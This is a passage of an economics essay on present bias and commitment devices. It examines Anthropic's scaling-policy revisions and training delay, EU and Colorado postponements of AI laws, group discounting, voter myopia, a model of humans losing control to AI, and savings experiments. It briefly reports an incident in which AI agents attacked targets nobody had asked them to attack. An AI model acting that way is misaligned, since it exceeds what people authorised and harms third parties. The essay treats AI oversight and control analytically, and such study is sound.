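Deferred pay can help when a manager would otherwise leave before the harm arrives, but only if the pay is delayed until then. Shares that vest after three years would make no difference in the example, where the number of experienced employees holds steady for five years. Deferred pay also wouldn't solve the training externality, because even a manager who cared about all of the company's future profits would refuse to spend 60 for an expected return of 50.

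Shared funding addresses that problem. In the example, a payment of just over 10 for each beginner would be enough to restart training, and a levy on every company in the industry could fund it. Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million to fund apprenticeships. Many have spent the money on training existing staff, so a levy meant to preserve entry-level jobs would have to reserve its funds for new recruits. Because the payment would arrive when the company bears the cost, it would also encourage training at companies with short-sighted managers or present bias, so a levy could succeed without showing why companies had stopped training.

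If present bias is why a company stops hiring and training junior staff, the company gains by restricting its own future choices, even if its competitors don't restrict theirs. It could sign a contract with a university to take 20 trainees a year for ten years and pay a penalty for each place it left empty. If the company had stopped only because it feared losing trainees to competitors, the same contract would lock in a loss of 10 on each trainee.

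Researchers could find out whether any company needs such a contract by comparing companies' multi-year hiring plans with the budgets they later adopted. A present-biased board would approve trainee posts for future years, cancel them when it was time to pay for them, even though the outlook hadn't changed, and then approve them again for later years. The hiring studies can't detect this pattern because they record how many people companies hired, not how many they had planned to hire.

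## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published its own long-term plan and a log of every revision, so outsiders can compare what it planned with what it later did. In September 2023 it promised to stop making its AI models more capable if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, but postponed the training of its next model anyway in November 2026. The promise was about developing AI rather than handing over a particular decision, but the two are connected because more capable models make further handover steps attractive, and AI companies now also hand over part of AI research itself.

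### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) covered the risk of catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, that would not happen without an AI model. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

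Anthropic committed that if a model reached ASL-3, it would protect the model well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it, and would not release it until thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe. If these safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling", delay the release, or both. It put off specifying ASL-4 but promised to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model. It expected the requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

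In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The promise had the form of a commitment device, but it was also easy to make in 2023, because any pause would come later while the benefit to Anthropic's reputation began at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A present-biased company might therefore make such a promise too readily, but a company with no present bias (β = 1) might also make it for the reputation and expect to drop it later.

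### How the escape clause grew

The 2023 policy had an escape clause, as many budget rules do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes its wording. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own being dangerous, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

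The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also urge the US government to act. Because several rivals were close behind, normal competition could meet this condition. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still began by calling itself a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

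OpenAI included a similar clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's clause was narrower in one respect, because it applied only if the rival had released the system, not if it was just close to building it. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. These commitments make the clause harder to use quietly, but OpenAI still decides whether the conditions are met.

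### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's main argument was that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

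Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

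Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to build expensive safeguards or stop. Any if-then commitment has this weakness when the party that bears the cost also judges whether the condition has been met. The weakness does not depend on present bias, and it gets worse when the evidence is ambiguous.

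Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it could not.

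Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It replaced the promise to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, public but non-binding safety goals, and a promise to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also kept a commitment to delay development of some models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It would delay such a model if it clearly had the lead and could not make a strong case that the model was safe, or if all its close competitors could make such a case and Anthropic's safeguards fell short of theirs. It made no commitment to delay when its rivals were close behind and had weak safeguards, which is when competition makes it hardest to delay.

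### How critics responded

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic staff had described the old one. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. The commenter argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that his earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses.

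Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to see the change more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, it could have paused and fallen behind, used the escape clause and argued that its own models added little risk, or openly withdrawn the promise. They prefer the open withdrawal and value the new risk reports, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

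Their argument is convincing if nothing could have made Anthropic keep the promise. But Anthropic might have kept a promise that carried a penalty for breaking it. Williams and Freund also suggest smaller unilateral commitments that Anthropic could keep, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

### From version 3.1 to the delay in November

None of the next four versions restored the pause. According to the log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added in April that it might pause even outside the two situations it had listed. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but it gives no condition that would trigger a pause. A second revision in April strengthened outside checks by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's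 directors, to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

In July Anthropic clarified when a model counts as speeding up AI research enough to trigger its remaining commitments to delay. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the overall pace of progress. The second condition would not be met if AI made progress much faster but other factors slowed it by as much, because the overall pace would not change. Anthropic said the threshold had been difficult to define.

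Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and wrote that he had become convinced of the need over the previous few months. According to the summary in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), one reason was that AI systems across the industry had begun to improve the next generation of AI systems. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

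On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

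Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This directly delays the handover of part of AI research to a new AI system. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period for all frontier developers of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

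Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but unlike the 2023 policy, it has no levels or tests to show when the condition has been met.

### How much time the delays gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% as long, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

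Repeating the 14-day wait for every new model would achieve more. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

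Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't make it more credible.

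The figure of two to three days measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. It leaves out any benefit from better security or from the staff who moved to safety work. Six weeks of successful work on protecting a model from theft could be worth much more than a three-day delay.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the race to build AI to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought 85 km/h was more accurate. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown, which he thinks would probably require an agreement with China, but he considers the wait useful practice.

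### Preference reversal, new information or competition

The withdrawal in February looks like a preference reversal, because Anthropic had chosen in advance to pause and then dropped the plan as its models approached the thresholds. An earlier and smaller revision fits present bias better. On 14 May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. A present-biased company would relax a requirement just as it takes effect. But companies also learn which requirements matter when they have to meet them, and Anthropic argued that the dangers addressed at ASL-3 mostly didn't involve theft by its own staff.

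The larger change in February fits present bias poorly. A present-biased company would break promises as they came due while leaving those about the distant future in place. Anthropic instead built the ASL-3 safeguards, which took considerable effort at the time, and gave up stricter requirements for levels it hadn't reached. It would have had to start preparing for those levels early, so dropping the requirements may also have brought some immediate relief, but outsiders can't tell how much.

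The delay in November also went against present bias, since Anthropic accepted a cost now for a benefit later. The cost may have been small. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

Anthropic withdrew the promise partly because of new information. It could not have known in 2023 how politics would change or exactly how its models would perform on tests. But its 2023 policy already described tests for dangerous abilities as "fundamentally difficult", and it already had strong rivals. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. It had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would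 coordinate, so its main error was in predicting what governments would do.

New information is a more plausible explanation for the autumn decision than for the February one. Amodei cited faster progress since the summer and a specific incident, neither of which he could have cited in February. Within nine months, Anthropic gave up a commitment to slow down and then slowed down voluntarily. Present bias alone would consistently favour immediate benefits, so it does not explain both changes.

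Competitive pressure best explains what Anthropic did in February. Like the insurance manager with a rival, a company under this pressure wants a rule only if it also binds its competitors. In February, Anthropic declined to bind itself alone to the strictest safeguards but recommended them for every developer. In November, it adopted a 14-day wait on its own and proposed one at least four times as long for everyone. Competition would produce that difference, but asking for a law is easy, and a company might also start with a short wait to see whether it works.

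Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise. A sophisticated planner in 2023 would have expected rivals not to pause, and made the commitment smaller or conditional on what they did. Anthropic had clearly considered this, because it ruled out rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Karnofsky, in an earlier report that commenters quoted under his post, had warned that responsible companies might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. After the withdrawal, the critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty. One reader, commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked where he had said so in advance, which is a fair question, since almost any failure looks predictable afterwards.

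Anthropic largely foresaw the competition but was too hopeful that governments would bind its rivals. That was a mistake about other people, whereas a naive present-biased company would be wrong about its own future willingness to pause. Either mistake could lead a company to make the same promise and later withdraw it. The results would have differed if governments had bound Anthropic's rivals, because a company that had only misjudged the politics would then have kept its promise.

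Two other explanations don't need present bias either. People outside Anthropic would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so even a patient company might give that harm too little weight. The people making the decisions had also partly changed, and a company's plans can change in this way without any individual changing their mind, as with Strotz's family of brothers. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but Amodei led the company throughout.

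### Who can cancel the commitments

| Commitment | Who can cancel it | Cost of cancelling it | Whether it binds rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause (2023) | Anthropic | Damage to its reputation | No |
| Conditional delays (version 3) | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Damage to its reputation | No, although they depend on what rivals do |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Probably little, as it is an experiment | No |
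| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress | Passing another law | Yes, in the United States |

Withdrawing the 2023 promise did limited damage to Anthropic's reputation. The company lost the trust of some people who care about AI safety, a group it partly recruits from. Investors seem to have minded less. On 19 November, less than nine months after the withdrawal, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay. The promise therefore did little to restrain the company once its leaders thought keeping it would be a mistake.

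The 14-day wait is an even weaker commitment. Anthropic says it hopes to formalise its new measures over time, but for now it could end this one without changing its main policy. The wait is easy to keep, though, and easier to judge than the 2023 promise, because anyone who knows when a model finished training can count 14 days, whereas deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold takes months of disputed testing. The independent evaluators to whom Anthropic has given employee-like access would have to check compliance, because outsiders cannot see how it uses a model internally.

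A law would solve more of the problem, because it would bind American rivals and Anthropic could not cancel it alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports Amodei's wish for a federal law that leaves states free to go further and does not weaken companies' liability for harm. But a law would not bind developers in China, and companies could still lobby Congress to shorten the pause.

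The 14-day wait could also provide better evidence of present bias than the 2023 promise did. Each time Anthropic finishes a frontier model, it will have to decide whether to hold back a new research tool that is ready to use. If Anthropic abandoned the wait because of competition or new information, it would probably do the same for later models. A naive present-biased company would make an exception for the model it had just finished, without having learned anything relevant, and sincerely plan to wait the full 14 days for the next one.

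## Legislatures that postpone their own AI laws

Legislatures often pass laws whose duties begin a year or more later. This gives companies time to prepare, and it lets legislators approve the duties while all the costs are still in the future. If legislators postpone the duties as the starting date approaches, they seem to show a preference reversal. The European Union and the US state of Colorado have postponed laws on AI systems that affect important decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

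### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include making human oversight possible. Their original starting date was 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later for systems built into products such as medical devices.

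In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates in its Digital Omnibus package. Parliament backed a delay on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators settled the final wording on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the decisive vote on 16 June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the new law came into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The first high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

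The duties for stand-alone systems are now due on 2 December 2027, and those for products on 2 August 2028. The delay did not affect anything already in force, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, and the same package added two new prohibitions.

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards turn the law's general requirements into procedures a company can follow, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have them before the duties began. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* says the Commission also wanted to reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation.

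The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said the final text "dilutes fundamental rights protections", in a critique listed by HaystackID's *Parliament Hits Pause on High-Risk AI Rules and Bans Nudifier Apps*. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that in Parliament, the right-wing group Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise and many French liberals and socialists abstained. Members were voting on the whole package, so the totals don't show how many objected to the delay itself.

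The missing standards are new information, at least compared with what legislators expected in 2024, so the delay is not a clean preference reversal. But the final law delays the duties for longer than the missing standards require. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are ready early in 2027, the duties still won't apply until December.

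The legislators postponed the duties for products, which were more than a year away when they voted. Present bias also does not easily explain this delay, unless manufacturers were about to start paying to prepare for the duties.

Concern about competition is a plausible motive for the delay. But the AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so European developers face the same rules as their foreign rivals in the European market. The concern makes more sense for European companies that use high-risk systems at home and compete abroad with companies that don't have to follow these rules.

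The end of 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, missing standards can't be the reason.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. The act required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take care to avoid discrimination, and required those that use them to assess the systems' effects. Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on a revision in the regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they agreed only to postpone the law to 30 June 2026.

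The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, reports a final Senate vote of 34 to 1 and a combined vote in both chambers of 91 to 7.

The replacement drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. According to the comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it also covers only systems that "materially influence" a decision, while the old law covered any that were a "substantial factor" in one. The state's attorney general must issue rules explaining "materially influence" by the day the law takes effect.

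Critics of the 2024 law complained that it was too broad, burdened businesses and left them unsure how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). The federal government also pressured the state. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that named Colorado's, and the federal government later joined a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, stressed in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new bill both repealed significant parts of the law and delayed it further.

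Colorado's case fits present bias less well than the EU's. Governor Polis already disliked the law when he signed it, so he did not change his mind. The executive order came after the first postponement, so it can't explain it, but disagreement among legislators can. Those who wanted to keep the law and those who wanted to weaken it could both accept a delay, because it didn't settle their dispute. The replacement law fits even less well, because a naive present-biased legislature would keep the duties in law and sincerely plan to start them next year, whereas Colorado's dropped most of them.

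### How a group can look present-biased when no member is

Suppose two legislators disagree only about how much the future matters. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and neither has present bias (β = 1). A law is about to take effect. Each legislator gains 100 now in avoided costs if they postpone it, or 138 next year if they let it start. They choose the option with the higher total value for the two of them.

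Getting 100 each now is worth 200 to the pair, and getting 138 each next year is worth 0.5 × 138 + 0.9 × 138 = 193.2, so they postpone the law. If they had decided a year earlier, 100 each in one year would have been worth 50 + 90 = 140, and 138 each in two years would have been worth 0.25 × 138 + 0.81 × 138 = 146.3. They would have voted to let the law start. The pair therefore passes the law a year ahead and postpones it when it is due to start.

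The impatient legislator always wants the 100 and the patient one always wants to wait, but how strongly each feels depends on how far away the outcomes are. The impatient legislator hardly cares about anything two years away, so the patient one's wishes dominate plans for the distant future. When the costs are immediate, both care about them fully.

The pair values a gain next year at 0.7 of the same gain today, but a gain the year after next at 0.76 of the same gain next year. Someone who fitted the β-δ formula to these two figures would conclude that the pair had a β of about 0.92. The reversal also happens only if the later gain falls within a fairly narrow range, here between about 132 and 143.

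In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that this is a general problem. If the members of a group discount the future at different constant rates, any consistent way of combining their preferences must either follow one member alone or sometimes override a unanimous wish. Adding up the members' valuations, as the two legislators do, always produces a present bias. In a related experiment, people chose between streams of payments for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of those choosing showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

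Legislatures vote, however, and a simple vote does not add up how strongly people feel. If a third legislator with a discount factor of 0.7 joined the other two, a majority would prefer the 100 (138 next year is worth only 96.6 to the new member). The majority would be the same whenever they voted, because with only two options each member's ranking stays the same over time. Jackson and Yariv found that voting causes a different problem when there are many options, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The result can then depend on which proposals come to a vote. Their result about present bias fits negotiations better, since members who care a great deal about something can give up other things to get it. Negotiation between Parliament, the Commission and the member states produced the Digital Omnibus.

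Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, show that a group can avoid reversals if each member's weight shrinks over time in line with their discount factor. The impatient legislator would have 36% of the total weight after one year, instead of half, and less than 0.3% after ten years. The pair would then stick to its original plan, but no legislature could ask impatient members to accept this loss of influence. Each new parliament also starts again with equal votes, which brings the reversals back.

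### Costs that fall on the next government

Elections can produce the same pattern even if everyone in a party agrees. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of governing in any future term and cares half as much about what happens while its rival governs. An outcome in a future term then counts for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 as much as the same outcome now. Because this weight is the same for every future term, the party behaves like a person with a β of 0.75, even though its members have no present bias and do not discount the future.

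Suppose a law causes a loss of 8 for the government in office when it starts and brings a benefit of 10 one term later. A party in office that multiplies all future losses and benefits by 0.75 compares 8 with 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and postpones the law. If asked whether the law should start next term, it compares 0.75 × 8 = 6 with 7.5 and says yes, even though it might not be in government then. It could also gain by letting someone else, such as an independent agency, decide when the law starts.

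The dates in the EU don't fit this explanation. The current Parliament sits until 2029, so most of the members who postponed the duties should still be there when they begin. Colorado fits better, because Governor Polis can't run for a third consecutive term and his successor takes office in January 2027. The old law would have been in force for about the last six months of his term, whereas the new one will be in force for only the last few days. But the attorney general enforces the law, and Polis had asked for changes long before the end of his term.

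The EU may also have changed its plan partly because the Parliament's members changed, as in Strotz's family of brothers. Voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024, after the old one had approved the AI Act.

### Whether voters reward preparation

Politicians may neglect the future because voters do. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the best-known evidence for this, compares spending on natural disasters with votes in 3,141 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparing for disasters.

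Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparation gained no measurable votes, yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects, but even a third of that return would exceed the amount spent.

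The evidence for present bias is more ambiguous than the title suggests. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief that helped a whole community. Almost all preparation helps whole communities. Healy and Malhotra also found that spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the last three, and concluded that voters were not especially shortsighted in that sense. But that test shows whether voters forget the past, and someone who remembers the past perfectly can still give too little weight to the future.

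*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters don't value preparation. In a survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. Voters also approved 82% of real referendums on preparing for disasters, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects, though the first figure covers only 11 referendums.

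If voters want prevention, they may fail to reward it because they rarely hear about it. State legislators also overestimated how much voters cared about relief, according to research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that Gilens and colleagues discuss. Both problems would stem from mistaken beliefs, which better information could correct.

These results don't rule out present bias, though. People answering a survey say what they want without having to pay for it that day, which is when a present-biased person makes good plans. Several of the referendums were on proposals to borrow the money, so voters could approve the work and leave most of the cost for later. A better test would compare support for the same flood defences under a tax that starts immediately and one that starts in two years.

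In Gailmard and Patty's model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but can't be sure of any politician's motives, and they still re-elect incumbents at very high rates.

AI laws, like flood defences, are politically weak because people rarely notice the harm they prevent. If the EU's duties stop an AI system from unfairly rejecting job applicants, those applicants will probably never know, but the companies that pay to comply will know who imposed the expense.

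### Policy myopia and the loss of human control

Sahoo, who blames such neglect for the loss of human control, describes three mechanisms that reinforce each other. First, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make dramatic, short-term problems seem more urgent than slow ones. Second, governments move money and experts from prevention to crises, until they no longer have the people to plan ahead or to challenge an AI system's recommendations. Third, the AI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier, and nobody can update them.

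The Digital Omnibus contains an example of the first. It newly bans apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The same package postponed duties meant to prevent less visible harm. But a ban of this kind is also easier to apply, since it does not have to wait for technical standards, and drawing attention to the scandal did not require an advanced AI system.

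Attention to slow dangers fades. Healy and Malhotra cite surveys in New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. Late in 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters ranked flood protection first. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it.

Sahoo's estimates of when people would lose control have much weaker support. He represents people's capacity to question and change AI systems' decisions as C, which changes from one year to the next as follows:

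Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − eDₜ − a)

Here D is the share of decisions left to AI systems, e is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating them, and a is the further loss in years when people don't use their capacity. He sets e at 0.08 and a at 0.09, based mainly on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgotten skills. If AI systems make every decision and people don't use their capacity, that capacity shrinks by 17% a year, and 6% of it is left after 15 years.

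His simulated ranges of 15 to 20 years without standard safeguards and 25 to 35 years with them both come from this equation. These safeguards include registers where people can contest decisions. Neither range uses data from any government's experience with AI. The first range becomes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 years with faster ones.

Sahoo is reassured that the outcome is the same at every rate and only the date changes, but the equation guarantees this. It has no term for training new experts or rebuilding an agency, so capacity can never rise, and any steady amount of delegation eventually reduces it to nothing. The main question is whether governments would rebuild lost capacity, and the equation assumes that they would not.

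He also tries to check the second mechanism against American budgets. By his count, federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. Even if the fall is real, the figures measure spending rather than people's ability to govern, and most of the fall cannot be due to AI.

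His proposals don't depend on the dates. He wants institutions that work on prevention to have budgets that only a supermajority could change, and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions even when an AI system would be faster. He would also set up permanent forums where regions and generations debate their values, and separate economic from political power, for example by limiting political speech by companies. He accepts that all this would waste resources, but considers the waste necessary to keep people able to govern.

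A supermajority rule could also protect a law's starting date, but it would have done little in these two cases. In Colorado, about 93% of the legislators who voted supported the replacement. In the European Parliament, 88% of those who voted for or against the final Omnibus were in favour. If abstentions had counted as votes, the Omnibus would have fallen 13 votes short of two thirds.

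## Commitment devices in field experiments

Individuals can bind their own future choices more easily than legislatures can, and economists have run field experiments that give people ways to do so. The best-known trials concern saving, smoking, phone use and exercise. These trials are relevant to AI because willingness to accept a restriction is one of the main signs of present bias, and because a limit on a person's own use of AI would have to work much like the devices they tested.

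### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits) with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Clients chose a date or an amount, and the bank refused withdrawals until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its only added benefit was the restriction. Clients could withdraw early only with documents proving a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area, and nobody did so in the first six months.

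The bank offered the account to 710 existing or former clients, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among those offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group. This difference was about 81% of average savings at the bank before the trial.

The average is not typical, because many clients barely used their accounts. Half of those with an account never added to the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only 6 of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. The bank also visited a third group to encourage them to save in their ordinary accounts. Average savings grew more in the SEED group than in this third group, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in the SEED group were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

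Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money showed a preference reversal were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The difference among men was small. Women might also have wanted to keep their savings away from husbands or relatives, which would be a good reason to lock up the money even with β = 1. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer increased women's decision-making power by 0.14 to 0.25 standard deviations. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely to sign up than single women, which counts against this explanation, but most single women there also live with relatives.

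A contract to stop smoking is harder to explain in this way. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes CARES, which the same bank offered to smokers it approached in the street. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and those who failed lost it to charity. Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. On average they staked about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. About two thirds of them failed the test.

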